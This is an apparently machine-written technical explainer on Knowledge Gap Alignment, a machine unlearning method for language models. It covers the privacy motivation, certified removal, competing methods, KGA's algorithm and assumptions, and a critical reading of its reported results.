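# Knowledge Gap Alignment (KGA), a method for making language models forget training data

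## What it means for a language model to forget training data

Knowledge Gap Alignment (KGA) is a machine unlearning method, which means it changes a trained model to remove the influence of chosen training examples. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *KGA*, designed it for models that classify, translate or generate text, and tested it on models with 40 to 251 million parameters. Machine unlearning is older than KGA and not limited to language, and researchers have differed over how a model should treat a text it has "forgotten".

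### Why deleting the record is not enough

If a company deletes a file, a language model already trained on it does not change. An administrator can delete one database record without affecting the rest, because each is stored separately, but a neural network doesn't store its training examples this way. Training starts with random values for the model's parameters and adjusts them in many small steps, each computed from a small batch of examples. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains why an example's effect is hard to undo. Each step builds on the earlier ones, so an example used early affects all that follows. The batches come in random order, and two runs on the same data can end with different parameters. No one has an efficient way to calculate what a single example contributed to the result. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen,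 Cooper and colleagues, 2024) concludes that nobody can cleanly locate one piece of information in a model's parameters and remove it.

An outsider can sometimes extract a document from a model that was trained on it. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), Jang, Yoon and colleagues gave GPT-Neo, an openly released language model, the first 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a publisher's contact page from its training data. The 1.3-billion-parameter version produced the rest of the page, including street addresses. They also cite the South Korean chatbot Iruda, which drew a lawsuit in 2021 after generating real people's home addresses and bank account numbers.

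Privacy law made the problem urgent. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a "right to be forgotten": they can demand, with exceptions, that a company erase their personal data. Bourtoule and colleagues find similar provisions in Californian and Canadian law. Erasure is among the data protection rights that people exercise most often, according to the European Data Protection Board's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026). Machine learning researchers usually assume that the right extends to models trained on the data, but Bogen and colleagues describe this as still very much up for debate. They add that destroying a whole model over one person's request would be an extreme reading of Article 17, since the model also learned from thousands of other people. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has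 ordered some companies to destroy models along with the data behind them, as Mehta, Pal and colleagues note in *Deep Unlearning via Randomized Conditionally Independent Hessians* (2022). Unlearning is an attempt to remove one person's influence on a model without destroying the model.

### The retrained model as the standard

Let $D$ be the full training data. The forget set, $D_f$, contains the examples to remove, and the retain set, $D_r$, contains the rest of $D$. The test set is outside $D$, because developers hold it back from training to measure how well the model does on new data. After unlearning, they can use it to check whether the model still works. It also provides a sample of how the model behaves on text it never trained on.

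The obvious way to remove $D_f$ is to train a new model from scratch on $D_r$ alone. $D_f$ cannot have shaped the new model's parameters, so researchers use this model as the standard for judging other methods. Because training is random, Bourtoule and colleagues define unlearning in terms of distributions of models. A procedure unlearns an example if training on the example and then applying the procedure yields the same distribution of models as never training on it. A company that uses such a procedure can show the data's owner that its current model could have come from training without that person's records.

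Retraining is slow and takes a lot of computation. Mehta and colleagues note that most models in commercial use need weeks of training and review, while deletion requests keep arriving. Jang and colleagues calculated that retraining a language model of 2.7 billion parameters takes about 3.5 million times as much computation as their unlearning method. The largest models are now far bigger, and Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, call even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for them.

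Some researchers work on exact unlearning, which keeps the full guarantee, and try to reduce the amount of retraining it requires. Others work on approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing model until it resembles a retrained one. Approximate methods, including KGA, need less computation but give a weaker guarantee.

The best-known exact method is SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated), by Bourtoule and colleagues. The developer splits the training data into shards and trains a model on each one independently. Each model trains on its shard slice by slice, and the developer saves the parameters before adding each new slice. The models vote on the output. Only one model has trained on any given example, so the developer can delete the example by retraining that model without it, starting from the last save before it was added.

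With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues handled 8 requests on a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times faster than by full retraining, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. The results were worse on harder tasks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, handling 39 requests was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy (counting an image as correct if the right label was among the top five) fell by 19.45 points because each model had too little data to learn from. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced this loss to about two points. Sharding also stops saving time once there are about three times as many requests as shards. The developer has to set it up before the original training, so it can't be used on a model that has already been trained in one piece.

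### Certified removal

How close to a retrained model is close enough? Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, gave the answer that Wang and colleagues quote as their definition of approximate unlearning. Call the training procedure $A$, so that $A(D)$ is the original model, and call the unlearning procedure $U$. It takes the data, the forget set and the original model, and returns a new model. For a given $\epsilon > 0$, $U$ performs $\epsilon$-certified removal if, for every training set $D$, every forget set $D_f$ within it and every collection $\mathcal{T}$ of possible models,

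$$e^{-\epsilon} \le \frac{\Pr\big(U(D, D_f, A(D)) \in \mathcal{T}\big)}{\Pr\big(A(D \setminus D_f) \in \mathcal{T}\big)} \le e^{\epsilon}.$$

The numerator is the probability that unlearning produces a model in $\mathcal{T}$, and the denominator is the probability that retraining does. Suppose retraining produces a model in some collection 10% of the time. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, unlearning must do so between 9.0% and 11.1% of the time, while $\epsilon = 1$ allows anything from 3.7% to 27.2%. A smaller $\epsilon$ therefore gives a stronger guarantee, and retraining itself achieves $\epsilon = 0$. Since the bound holds for every collection of models, someone who inspects the parameters can learn little about whether the deleted examples were ever in the training data. Guo and colleagues wrote the condition for a single example. The version above, for a whole set, is the one in the KGA paper,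 and *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) also extends the definition to sets.

A weaker definition of forgetting, which only requires a model's parameters to be close to those of a retrained model, can fail to hide which examples were deleted. Guo and colleagues show this with a linear model that has a separate weight for each training example. Each weight starts at zero and changes only if its example is in the training data. If an unlearning method shrinks a deleted example's weight to 0.001, the model is very close to the retrained one, but the nonzero weight reveals that the example was in the original data, because retraining would have left that weight at exactly zero. Their remedy is to add enough random noise during the original training to hide whatever small residue the later correction leaves.

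Their proof covers linear classifiers. Wang and colleagues prove no value of $\epsilon$ for KGA, and in their paper the definition states a goal.

### Output distributions and KL divergence

Most work on large networks compares the models' outputs, because comparing distributions over millions of parameters is infeasible. A language model's output distribution is the list of probabilities it assigns to every token in its vocabulary, or to every label if the model is a classifier.

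The usual measure of how far one such distribution lies from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$KL(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero when the two are equal and grows as they part. Imagine a vocabulary of three words, and a letter in the forget set with the phrase "thank you for your help". After "thank you for your", the original model gives "help" a probability of 0.90, and "time" and "letter" 0.05 each. A retrained model has not had the letter, but the phrase is common, and it gives 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the original from the retrained model is $0.90 \ln(0.90/0.60) + 2 \times 0.05 \ln(0.05/0.20)$, or about 0.23. Swap the two distributions and the result is about 0.31, so the order matters.

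### Rival targets for the forget set

By 2023 researchers were training models towards different behaviour on forgotten data. Those who take retraining as the target want 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 in the example above. They want the person to be in the same position as if they had never handed over the data, which is also the reason behind the legal right. SISA reaches this target by retraining part of the model. Mehta and colleagues approximate it by calculation, with a method that Wang and colleagues call LCODEC.

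LCODEC starts from a correction well known in statistics. The gradient of the loss (the model's error) on the example to be forgotten shows which way that example had been pulling the parameters. The second derivatives of the loss, collected in a matrix called the Hessian, describe how the error curves, and hence how far the parameters would move before settling without the example. For a model with parameters $w$ trained on $n$ examples, the correction for an example $z$ is

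$$w' = w + \frac{1}{n-1} H^{-1} \nabla f(w, z),$$

where $f$ is the loss on one example and $H$ is the Hessian over the remaining data. For a large network nobody can compute this in full. The text classifier in the KGA experiments has 67 million parameters, so its Hessian would have some 4.5 quadrillion entries, and the work of inverting such a matrix grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Mehta and colleagues therefore update only a few of them. They add random noise to the example many times over, run each noisy copy through the network, and use a statistical test to pick out the parts of each layer whose activity accounts for the changes in the loss. Those parts get the correction and the rest stay put. The guarantee behind the full correction depends on a convex loss, roughly one with a single valley, and deep networks do not have that.

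Jang and colleagues worried instead about an attacker who types in the start of a private text and gets the rest. They therefore wanted the model to stop producing the text, and their method, gradient ascent, trains it to do so directly. Ordinary training lowers the loss $-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. Gradient ascent raises this loss on the forget set, which makes the text less and less likely. In the toy example, the probability of "help" falls from 0.90 to 0.60 and keeps falling, since the loss has no maximum at which to stop.

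Gradient ascent has no retrained model in its objective, but it still needs an outside criterion for when to stop. Jang and colleagues count a text as forgotten once the model reproduces it no better than it reproduces, on average, text that was never in its training data. Before unlearning, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo ranked the correct next token highest 92.2% of the time on the 32 passages to be forgotten. Unlearning reduced this to 30.4%, just under the threshold of 33.3%. Average accuracy on nine standard benchmarks fell only from 49.8% to 49.7%, but the score on dialogue tasks fell from 11.5 to 8.5. In the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, the dialogue score fell from 9.4 to 2.6. Despite this damage, gradient ascent played a large part in later work on larger language models.

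*Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, by Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, introduces Bad Teacher, a method that aims to make a model's outputs on the forget set random. The model to be changed, called the student, begins as a copy of the original and trains against two teachers. It learns to match the original model on retained data and an untrained network with random parameters on the forget set. KL divergence measures the mismatch in both cases. Random outputs are meant to protect privacy, because a model that is always wrong about certain examples draws attention to them, and an observer could work out what the company had tried to hide.

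Chundawat and colleagues write that a model that forgets Boeing aircraft should still classify most pictures of them as aeroplanes, as a model trained without them would, so they do not treat random behaviour as the ideal. Some of their image results bear this out. After they removed pictures of babies from the category "people", a retrained network still classified 82% of those pictures correctly and theirs 77%, presumably because the remaining pictures of people kept the category intact. But their objective trains the student to match a random teacher, which in the three-word example gives each word a probability of about one third. A student that already matched the retrained model exactly would still have a divergence of about 0.14 from this teacher, and training to reduce it would push the student away from the retrained model's predictions.

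A language model can sometimes complete a passage word for word without having trained on it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, collected 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word from the first half, deleted those passages from the data and trained again from scratch. The retrained models still completed about 40% of them. Many of these passages had remained in the data as near-copies or fragments, and stricter filtering cut the figure to about 1%, but some were simply predictable, such as sequences that count upwards. Translating or classifying an unfamiliar sentence is much easier than reciting it, and Wang and colleagues object to Bad Teacher because a model can still handle text it never saw.

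## How KGA works and what it assumes

Wang and colleagues want the unlearned model to handle a forgotten text as it would any text outside its training data. Since the method has to work without a retrained model, they look at how the original model, $A_D$, handles other texts it has never seen.

These texts form the extra set, $D_n$, which shares no examples with the training data but should have a similar distribution. Training the unlearned model, $A^*$, to give the same outputs on the forget set as $A_D$ gives on $D_n$ could teach it wrong labels, because the two sets contain different texts with different correct answers. Suppose the model sorts contract clauses by type, as in one of the KGA experiments. If the forgotten clause deals with governing law and the new one with termination, copying the output would teach the model to label the governing-law clause as termination.

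Wang and colleagues define the knowledge gap as the distance between the output distributions of two models that have the same architecture but different training data. A gap measured on one text can serve as a target on another, even where a distribution can't. On a new text, they measure the gap between $A_D$, which has not trained on the text, and a helper model that has. Then they adjust $A^*$, the model that should forget, until its outputs on a forgotten text are equally far from those of a second helper, which trained on that text.

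Other methods specify what the model should output. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes one that pushes the model towards equal probabilities for every word in the vocabulary, and another that replaces the names in a forgotten text with unrelated ones and uses the resulting predictions as the target. Bad Teacher, which uses a random network, is another such method. Wang and colleagues object to such a target, and *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) raises the same objection. KGA does not prescribe a wrong answer. It also constrains the output less, since many different distributions lie at the same distance from a given one.

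### Origins in knowledge-adaptation priors

Wang and colleagues credit the inspiration to Khan and Swaroop (2021), in *Knowledge-Adaptation Priors*. Their method updates a trained model after a change, such as the addition or removal of data, without training it again from scratch. The developer keeps the old parameters $w_*$ and a memory of past inputs, and penalises any new parameters $w$ by

$$K(w) = D_f\big(f(w) \,\|\, f(w_*)\big) + \tau D_w(w \,\|\, w_*).$$

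The first term measures how far the new model's outputs on the memory have moved from the old model's, and the second measures how far the parameters have moved. The number $\tau$ sets the balance between the two. To remove example $k$, with loss $\ell_k$, the developer minimises $-\ell_k(w) + K(w)$. The first part is gradient ascent on that example's loss, and the penalty $K(w)$ limits other changes to the model.

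For generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, this gives exactly the retrained model if the memory holds all the past inputs. Let $L$ be the original training loss over all examples, including a regulariser of strength $\delta$ that keeps the parameters small. Write $\phi_i$ for the features of example $i$ and $h_i(w)$ for the model's prediction on it. With $\tau = 1$ and suitable distance measures, the gradient of the penalty is

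$$\nabla K(w) = \sum_i \phi_i \big[h_i(w) - h_i(w_*)\big] + \delta (w - w_*) = \nabla L(w) - \nabla L(w_*).$$

Adding and subtracting the true labels gives the second equality. Because the original training ended at a minimum, $\nabla L(w_*)$ is zero. The penalty therefore has the same gradient as the original loss, and subtracting $\ell_k$ leaves the loss on the remaining data.

In a deep network the features also depend on the parameters, so the terms no longer cancel. Khan and Swaroop derive the remainder, which depends on the old model's errors on its training examples. After removing every 8 from a set of handwritten digits, they kept a logistic regression model close to 90% accuracy with 5% of the past data in memory, while retraining on stored examples with their true labels needed 10%. On a larger image network, where the terms do not cancel, their basic method fell visibly short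 of full retraining in a test of adding data, even with half the past data in memory.

Wang and colleagues cite this weakness on deep networks as a reason for a new method. KGA still compares the model's outputs with those of the old model, but it drops the distance between parameters and replaces $-\ell_k$ with a term that matches knowledge gaps. It doesn't try to recover the old gradient, so it loses the proof that the result equals retraining.

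### The algorithm

KGA needs the original model, the forget set $D_f$, the retain set $D_r$ and the extra set $D_n$. It then proceeds as follows.

1. The developer trains two helper models with the same architecture as $A_D$: $A_f$ on the forget set and $A_n$ on the extra set. Because these sets may be small, the developer can add a few retained examples or start from a pretrained language model.
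2. The developer copies $A_D$ into $A^*$. From here on only $A^*$ changes.
3. The algorithm draws random pairs $(y, z)$, with $y$ from $D_f$ and $z$ from $D_n$, and computes the alignment loss
$$\mathcal{L}_a = \sum_{(y,z)} \Big| KL\big(A^*(y) \,\|\, A_f(y)\big) - KL\big(A_D(z) \,\|\, A_n(z)\big) \Big|.$$
4. It draws several batches of retained examples $x$ and computes the retain loss
$$\mathcal{L}_r = \sum_{x} KL\big(A^*(x) \,\|\, A_D(x)\big).$$
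5. It updates $A^*$ to reduce $\mathcal{L}_a + \alpha \mathcal{L}_r$, and returns to step 3.
6. At regular intervals it computes the average discrepancy between the two gaps. Training stops once this falls to $\sigma$ times its value before the first update, or after a maximum number of steps.

The second divergence in $\mathcal{L}_a$ is the reference gap. It involves only fixed models, so it stays constant for each $z$. The first divergence compares $A^*$ with a model that has trained on $y$. In the case Wang and colleagues have in mind, $A_D$ and $A_f$ have both trained on $y$ and respond to it alike, so this gap starts too small. Training then moves $A^*$ away from $A_f$ until it differs from $A_f$ as much as a model that never saw the text would. Each divergence compares two models on the same text, and the loss compares the two resulting numbers. The loss never compares outputs for two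 different texts, although Lizzo and Heck summarise KGA as bringing predictions on the forget set close to a teacher's predictions on unrelated data.

The retain loss preserves the model's other abilities. It is zero at the start, when $A^*$ and $A_D$ are identical, and grows if $A^*$ drifts from $A_D$ on retained data.

Just after the formula for $\mathcal{L}_a$, Wang and colleagues mistakenly write that $y$ comes from $D_n$ and $z$ from $D_f$. In both the formula's summation and the algorithm, $y$ comes from the forget set, $D_f$, and $z$ from the extra set, $D_n$. Implementing the sentence as written would change the model's behaviour on the texts in the extra set and leave the texts to be forgotten out of the first term.

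The paper sets both $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ to 0.1. The example commands in Wang and colleagues' published code use a retain weight of 0.1 for classification but 0.3 for translation and dialogue, and a stopping value of 0.05 for dialogue. Running those commands will therefore not reproduce the paper's settings.

Wang and colleagues added the stopping rule because they found it hard to choose a validation set, the held-out data normally used to decide when to stop training. With $\sigma = 0.1$, training stops once the discrepancy has fallen to 10% of its initial value. Because the threshold is relative, a model that starts with a large discrepancy can stop with a larger one than another model had at the start.

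### The similar-gap assumption

KGA assumes that seen and unseen data with similar distributions produce similar gaps. If $A_D$ and $A_n$ differ by some amount on new texts, a model that never saw the forget set should differ from $A_f$ by about the same amount on the forget set. Wang and colleagues could have checked this directly, because they retrained a model without the forget set for each of their main comparisons. They report how closely KGA's outputs match the retrained model's, but they don't compare the retrained model's gap from $A_f$ on the forget set with the gap between $A_D$ and $A_n$ on new texts.

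Wang and colleagues also don't list conditions under which the assumption fails, but several follow from the way the method works. First, the forget set may be unlike the extra set. They say KGA suits forgotten data from any distribution, yet they ask for an extra set that resembles the training data as a whole. If a deletion request covers one person's letters, full of unusual names and phrases, a typical sample of new text would give the wrong reference. The paper doesn't give the extra set's size or source. For classification, the published code reads the new examples from a list of indices, which suggests they came from the same dataset as the training data.

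Differences in how the helpers are trained can also change the gaps. If $A_n$ trains on many more examples than $A_f$, or for longer, one may fit its data more closely than the other. The gaps would then differ even if $A_D$ had seen neither set.

KGA can also remove too much when the deleted texts overlap with the retained data. A company may delete one copy of a text while close variants stay in the training data, so a retrained model would still handle that text almost as well as the original model does. New texts without such variants would produce a larger reference gap, and matching it would remove knowledge that the retained data supports. Similarly, if the original model never memorised a text, its output may already be right, and KGA can still change it. *Confess What You Know* (2026) calls a mismatch between the forget set and what the model has memorised "forget-set misalignment",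 and notes that unlearning experiments usually assume there is none.

### Equal gaps with unequal behaviour

Matching the reference gap may not give the right output, even if that gap is correct. Wang and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, but a hypothetical two-class classifier shows how it arises. Each probability below is the one a model gives to the correct class, and divergences are in nats (using natural logarithms).

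For a new example $z$, let $A_n$ give 0.90 and $A_D$, which has not seen it, 0.793. The reference gap is

$$0.793 \ln\frac{0.793}{0.90} + 0.207 \ln\frac{0.207}{0.10} \approx 0.05.$$

A retrained model would also give about 0.793 to an equally difficult forgotten example $y$. If $A_f$ gives it 0.90 and the original model gives it 0.999, the starting gap is about 0.10. This is twice the reference, so training has to shrink it.

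Two values of $A^*(y)$ produce a gap of 0.05: the intended 0.793, and 0.979. KL divergence is zero at 0.90 and grows in both directions, so a model can have the same loss whether it is less or more confident than its helper. Gradient descent in small steps from 0.999 reaches 0.979 first, where the alignment loss for this pair is zero and the probability stops falling. With $\sigma = 0.1$, training on this pair alone would stop even earlier, at about 0.982. The unlearned model would remain far more confident on the deleted example than on a comparable new one, and an outsider can use that kind of difference to guess what was in the training data.

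The result depends on where the original model starts. The next table keeps $A_f(y)$ at 0.90 and the reference gap at 0.05.

| Original model's probability for $y$ | Starting gap | Effect of matching the reference gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.100 | falls to 0.979 |
| 0.92 | 0.002 | rises to 0.979 |
| 0.88 | 0.002 | falls to 0.793 |
| 0.50 | 0.511 | rises to 0.793 |

The second row is the most awkward case. The original model is slightly more confident than the helper, but the gap is too small, and the quickest way to widen it is to make the model even more confident. Unlearning would then strengthen the model's response to the example it is supposed to forget. The retain loss does little to prevent this, because it only measures changes on other data and favours staying close to the original model.

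Because a translation model chooses among thousands of tokens, many more than two distributions lie at any given distance from the helper's. In practice, updates for other examples also change the shared parameters and may move $A^*$ past the wrong solution. The example therefore shows a possible failure, and nobody has measured how often it happens in the models that Wang and colleagues trained. One could check for it by recording, for each forgotten example, whether $A_D$ and then $A^*$ are more or less confident than $A_f$.

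### One target for easy and hard examples

Random pairing has a further consequence that Wang and colleagues do not spell out. Each forgotten example meets many different new examples during training. Let $g$ be its current gap and $r(z)$ the reference gap of a new example. On average, the alignment loss for the forgotten example is

$$\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|g - r(z)\big|.$$

Each $z$ pulls $g$ towards its own gap, and all the pulls are equally strong because an absolute difference has the same slope at any distance. They balance when half the reference gaps lie on each side of $g$, so the target for $g$ is their median. If the reference gaps are 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60, every forgotten example is pulled towards 0.05, however easy or hard it is.

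Wang and colleagues say that they pair examples at random to avoid overfitting to specific ones. The price is that no forgotten example has a target of its own, although retraining affects examples very differently. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, use a memorisation score to express this. For an example with input $x$ and correct label $c$, the score is

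$$\Pr[\text{correct with } (x,c) \text{ in training}] - \Pr[\text{correct without it}],$$

where the probabilities range over repeated training runs. Suppose models classify an ordinary photograph of a dog correctly 99% of the time after training on it and 98% of the time otherwise. Its score is 0.01, and there is almost nothing to unlearn. A mislabelled photograph might score 0.85, because a model can only give the "correct" label by memorising it. In tests on image classifiers, Zhao and colleagues found that most unlearning methods did worse on highly memorised forget sets. Splitting the forget set into more uniform groups and unlearning each one separately improved several leading methods. KGA could borrow this by pairing each forgotten text with new texts of similar difficulty, but Wang and colleagues did not try it.

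In translation experiments by KGA's developers, the model translated the hardest groups of forgotten sentences better after unlearning than before. The developers suggest that KGA moves the model's performance on forgotten data towards its performance on unseen data, regardless of difficulty.

Variation among the reference gaps also complicates the stopping rule, which the paper describes only as using an average. If this means the average absolute difference over random pairs, its minimum with the five gaps above is 0.134, reached when every forgotten example's gap equals the median. Training could then never reach a threshold of one tenth of the starting value if that value was below 1.34, and would run to its maximum number of steps. If the rule instead compares the average gap of the forgotten examples with the average reference gap, errors can cancel. For example, two forgotten examples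 with gaps of 0 and 0.10 have an average of 0.05, which matches a reference average of 0.05 even though neither example's gap does.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, found that stopping rules based on averages cause problems in other unlearning methods. They trained Google's PaLM 2 language model on 300 planted examples, including random strings and made-up private facts, and then unlearned one type at a time. They tracked progress with a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to predict whether an example was in its training data. When they unlearned the random strings by further training on retained data, the attack was least successful after two passes. By the tenth pass it was as accurate as before unlearning, because the model's loss on the strings had grown large enough for the attack to identify them.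 For the private facts, the attack's accuracy fell slowly and never dropped below 80%.

Hayes and colleagues tried giving each random string its own stopping point. They ran gradient ascent on the strings and left each one out of further updates once its probability had fallen to the level expected of an unseen string. The probabilities of many excluded strings kept falling anyway, probably because the model was learning to assign a low probability to any random string. The attack still succeeded more than 75% of the time. It is therefore doubtful that a separate target for each example would be enough for KGA, since its updates also act on shared parameters.

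Newer work on images is more encouraging. *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (2026) introduces SALA, which works on individual examples. After SALA removed 5% of a standard image dataset, an attack called RULI scored 52.1%, close to the 50.2% it scored against a retrained model. RULI scored 74.4% against SalUn, an earlier method that trains selected parameters on wrong labels. SALA took 38 seconds, compared with about 24 minutes for retraining.

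### No proof of removal

KGA has no proof of $\epsilon$-certified removal. Guo and colleagues needed both added noise and an upper limit on the error left after their correction, and KGA has neither. KGA's threshold $\sigma$ limits an average over outputs, and the two-class example shows that this average can be small while the model still responds distinctively to a deleted example.

A different algorithm can provably make neural networks forget. In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) first shrink the original model's parameters, if necessary, to fit within a fixed radius. This limits how far the model can be from one that never saw the forget set. They then continue training on the retain set alone, capping the size of each gradient and adding random noise after each step. The noise gradually makes it hard to tell which of the two models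 the training started from, and the proof needs no assumption about the shape of the loss. They note that the same training without the caps and noise may cause some forgetting but gives no formal guarantee.

Their argument does not apply to KGA, whose algorithm has no caps or noise and uses the forget set throughout. Each update depends on forgotten examples and on $A_f$, a model trained on them, so the updates could pass on information about the deleted data. This doesn't rule out a future proof, but it would need a different argument.

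Wang and colleagues acknowledge that approximate unlearning cannot ensure exact removal. They also write that KGA achieves the best forgetting among the methods they compared "according to the definition" of certified removal. They base this claim on scores that measure how well the models perform and how closely their outputs match a retrained model's, but comparing output scores cannot establish certified removal.

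Guarantees fitted to individual examples are even further off. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) adapts the amount of noise to the example being removed, so an ordinary example needs less noise than the worst case. For training that itself includes noise, the full proof covers only ridge regression, a simple linear method, and deep networks remain an open problem. Methods without certificates have to rely on experiments. According to *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026), these usually combine strong attacks on the unlearned model with simple measures of its usefulness and speed.

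## Does a model unlearned with KGA behave as if retrained?

Models unlearned with KGA have average scores close to those of retrained models, but they match retrained models much less closely on individual examples. On the hardest sentences, KGA changes the model in the opposite direction from retraining. These results come from experiments in Wang and colleagues' own paper.

### Tasks and scores

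For classification, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT with 67 million parameters, on 110,156 contract provisions from the LEDGAR collection, with 13 possible labels. For translation they used IWSLT14, with 168,905 German sentences and their English translations. For dialogue they used PersonaChat, with 81,032 examples from conversations that crowd workers wrote around short character descriptions. The translation and dialogue models are transformers with 91 million parameters each. In the main comparison, the forget set is roughly a thousandth of each dataset: 100 examples for LEDGAR and IWSLT14, and 10 conversations (about 100 examples) for PersonaChat.

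Each task has its own measure of quality. F1, used for LEDGAR, combines correct labels ($TP$), wrongly assigned labels ($FP$) and missed labels ($FN$) as $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, here multiplied by 100. BLEU rates a translation from 0 to 100 by counting the word sequences, up to four words long, that it shares with a human translation. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text of $T$ tokens:

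$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 30 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

Wang and colleagues add two scores of their own. Language model probability distance (LPD) is $|x-y|/y$, where $x$ is the perplexity of the correct output under the unlearned model and $y$ is its perplexity under the retrained model. If the retrained model's perplexity is 20, an unlearned model with a perplexity of either 10 or 30 has an LPD of 0.5. The proportion of decreased language model probability (PDLP) is the percentage of examples whose correct output is less likely under the unlearned model than under the original model.

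For LEDGAR, the paper also reports what it calls the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but its formula averages $KL(p\,\|\,q)$ and $KL(q\,\|\,p)$, which gives a symmetrised KL divergence. The standard Jensen–Shannon divergence averages $KL(p\,\|\,m)$ and $KL(q\,\|\,m)$, where $m = (p+q)/2$. For the distributions (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), the paper's formula gives 0.27 and the standard one gives 0.06. The standard divergence cannot exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.69, but the paper reports 3.69 for Bad Teacher on the LEDGAR forget set. The paper's figures are therefore not comparable with Jensen–Shannon figures from other work.

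### Closeness to the retrained model

Each cell in the table gives the value for the test set first and the forget set second. LPD compares a model with the retrained one, so the first two rows have no LPD values.

| Model | LEDGAR F1 | IWSLT BLEU | IWSLT LPD | PersonaChat perplexity | PersonaChat LPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.1 / 98.2 | 29.0 / 47.2 | – | 30.7 / 15.6 | – |
| Retrained | 96.2 / 95.5 | 28.6 / 31.5 | – | 30.8 / 29.5 | – |
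| SISA | 95.5 / 94.6 | 21.3 / 21.6 | 0.85 / 0.80 | 44.2 / 43.1 | 0.52 / 0.56 |
| LCODEC | 95.8 / 99.3 | – | – | – | – |
| Bad Teacher | 96.0 / 17.1 | 28.1 / 0.0 | 0.30 / 1,900 | 32.7 / 58,000 | 0.25 / 4,300 |
| KGA | 96.0 / 96.4 | 28.4 / 29.4 | 0.28 / 0.91 | 32.1 / 29.4 | 0.20 / 0.52 |

Translation gives the clearest evidence of forgetting. The original model scores 47.2 on the sentences to be forgotten and 29.0 on new ones. Retraining without the deleted sentences lowers the score on them to 31.5, and KGA lowers it to 29.4, while Bad Teacher leaves the model unable to translate them at all. If the aim is for the model to treat deleted sentences like any others it hasn't seen, KGA is clearly better than Bad Teacher. It overshoots retraining by about two points, and has a smaller gap between its scores on deleted and new sentences than the retrained model does.

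The average forget-set perplexities are even closer for dialogue, at 29.4 for KGA and 29.5 for retraining, but the LPD is 0.52. Computed from the two averages, it would be 0.003, so Wang and colleagues must have calculated it for each response and then averaged. KGA's perplexity on a forgotten response is therefore typically well above or well below the retrained model's, and these differences cancel in the mean.

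Some of this mismatch could be chance, since two training runs never produce quite the same model. The test set shows roughly how much, because the distances there include the random variation between runs. KGA's model and the retrained one differ on it by 0.20 for dialogue and 0.28 for translation. On the forget sets, the distances are 0.52 and 0.91, about three times as large. Most of the mismatch therefore seems to concern the examples that KGA was supposed to handle as a retrained model would.

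Wang and colleagues write that KGA is closer to the retrained model on the forget set than the other methods are. In their own table, however, SISA is closer for translation, scoring 0.80 against KGA's 0.91. On LEDGAR, KGA and SISA tie on the forget set, each with an F1 0.9 points from the retrained model's and a divergence of 0.05. On the LEDGAR test set, Bad Teacher and KGA both have an F1 of 96.0, but Bad Teacher's outputs are closer to the retrained model's, with a divergence of 0.03 against KGA's 0.06.

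LEDGAR is a weak test. The original model's F1 on the forget set is only 2.7 points higher than the retrained model's, and each of the set's 100 provisions accounts for about one point. LCODEC's F1 on the forgotten provisions rose from 98.2 to 99.3, although unlearning should have lowered it, yet its divergence from the retrained model was 0.06, close to KGA's 0.05.

A model's general quality also affects how close its scores are to the retrained model's, so the comparison doesn't measure forgetting alone. SISA is an exact method, so the forgotten examples have no influence on its final model. Its BLEU score on the forget set still differs from the retrained model's by ten points, because each of its five component models learned from only a fifth of the data. Another method can therefore score closer to the retrained model than SISA does and still retain something about the deleted data.

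### Side effects and running time

Retraining without a thousandth of the data should make other texts slightly less likely about as often as slightly more likely. After retraining, 51.0% of the translation test set and 48.7% of the dialogue test set did become less likely. After KGA, 58.4% of the translation test set became less likely. In dialogue, deleting ten conversations with KGA lowered the probability of the correct reply in 70.0% of unrelated test cases, almost as many as with Bad Teacher (71.9%). These percentages (PDLP) ignore the size of each change, and average test perplexity rose only from 30.7 to 32.1, so the damage is small but widespread. On the forget sets, KGA is close to retraining. It made 94.0% of translations and 98.7% of dialogue replies less likely, compared with 96.0% of each after retraining.

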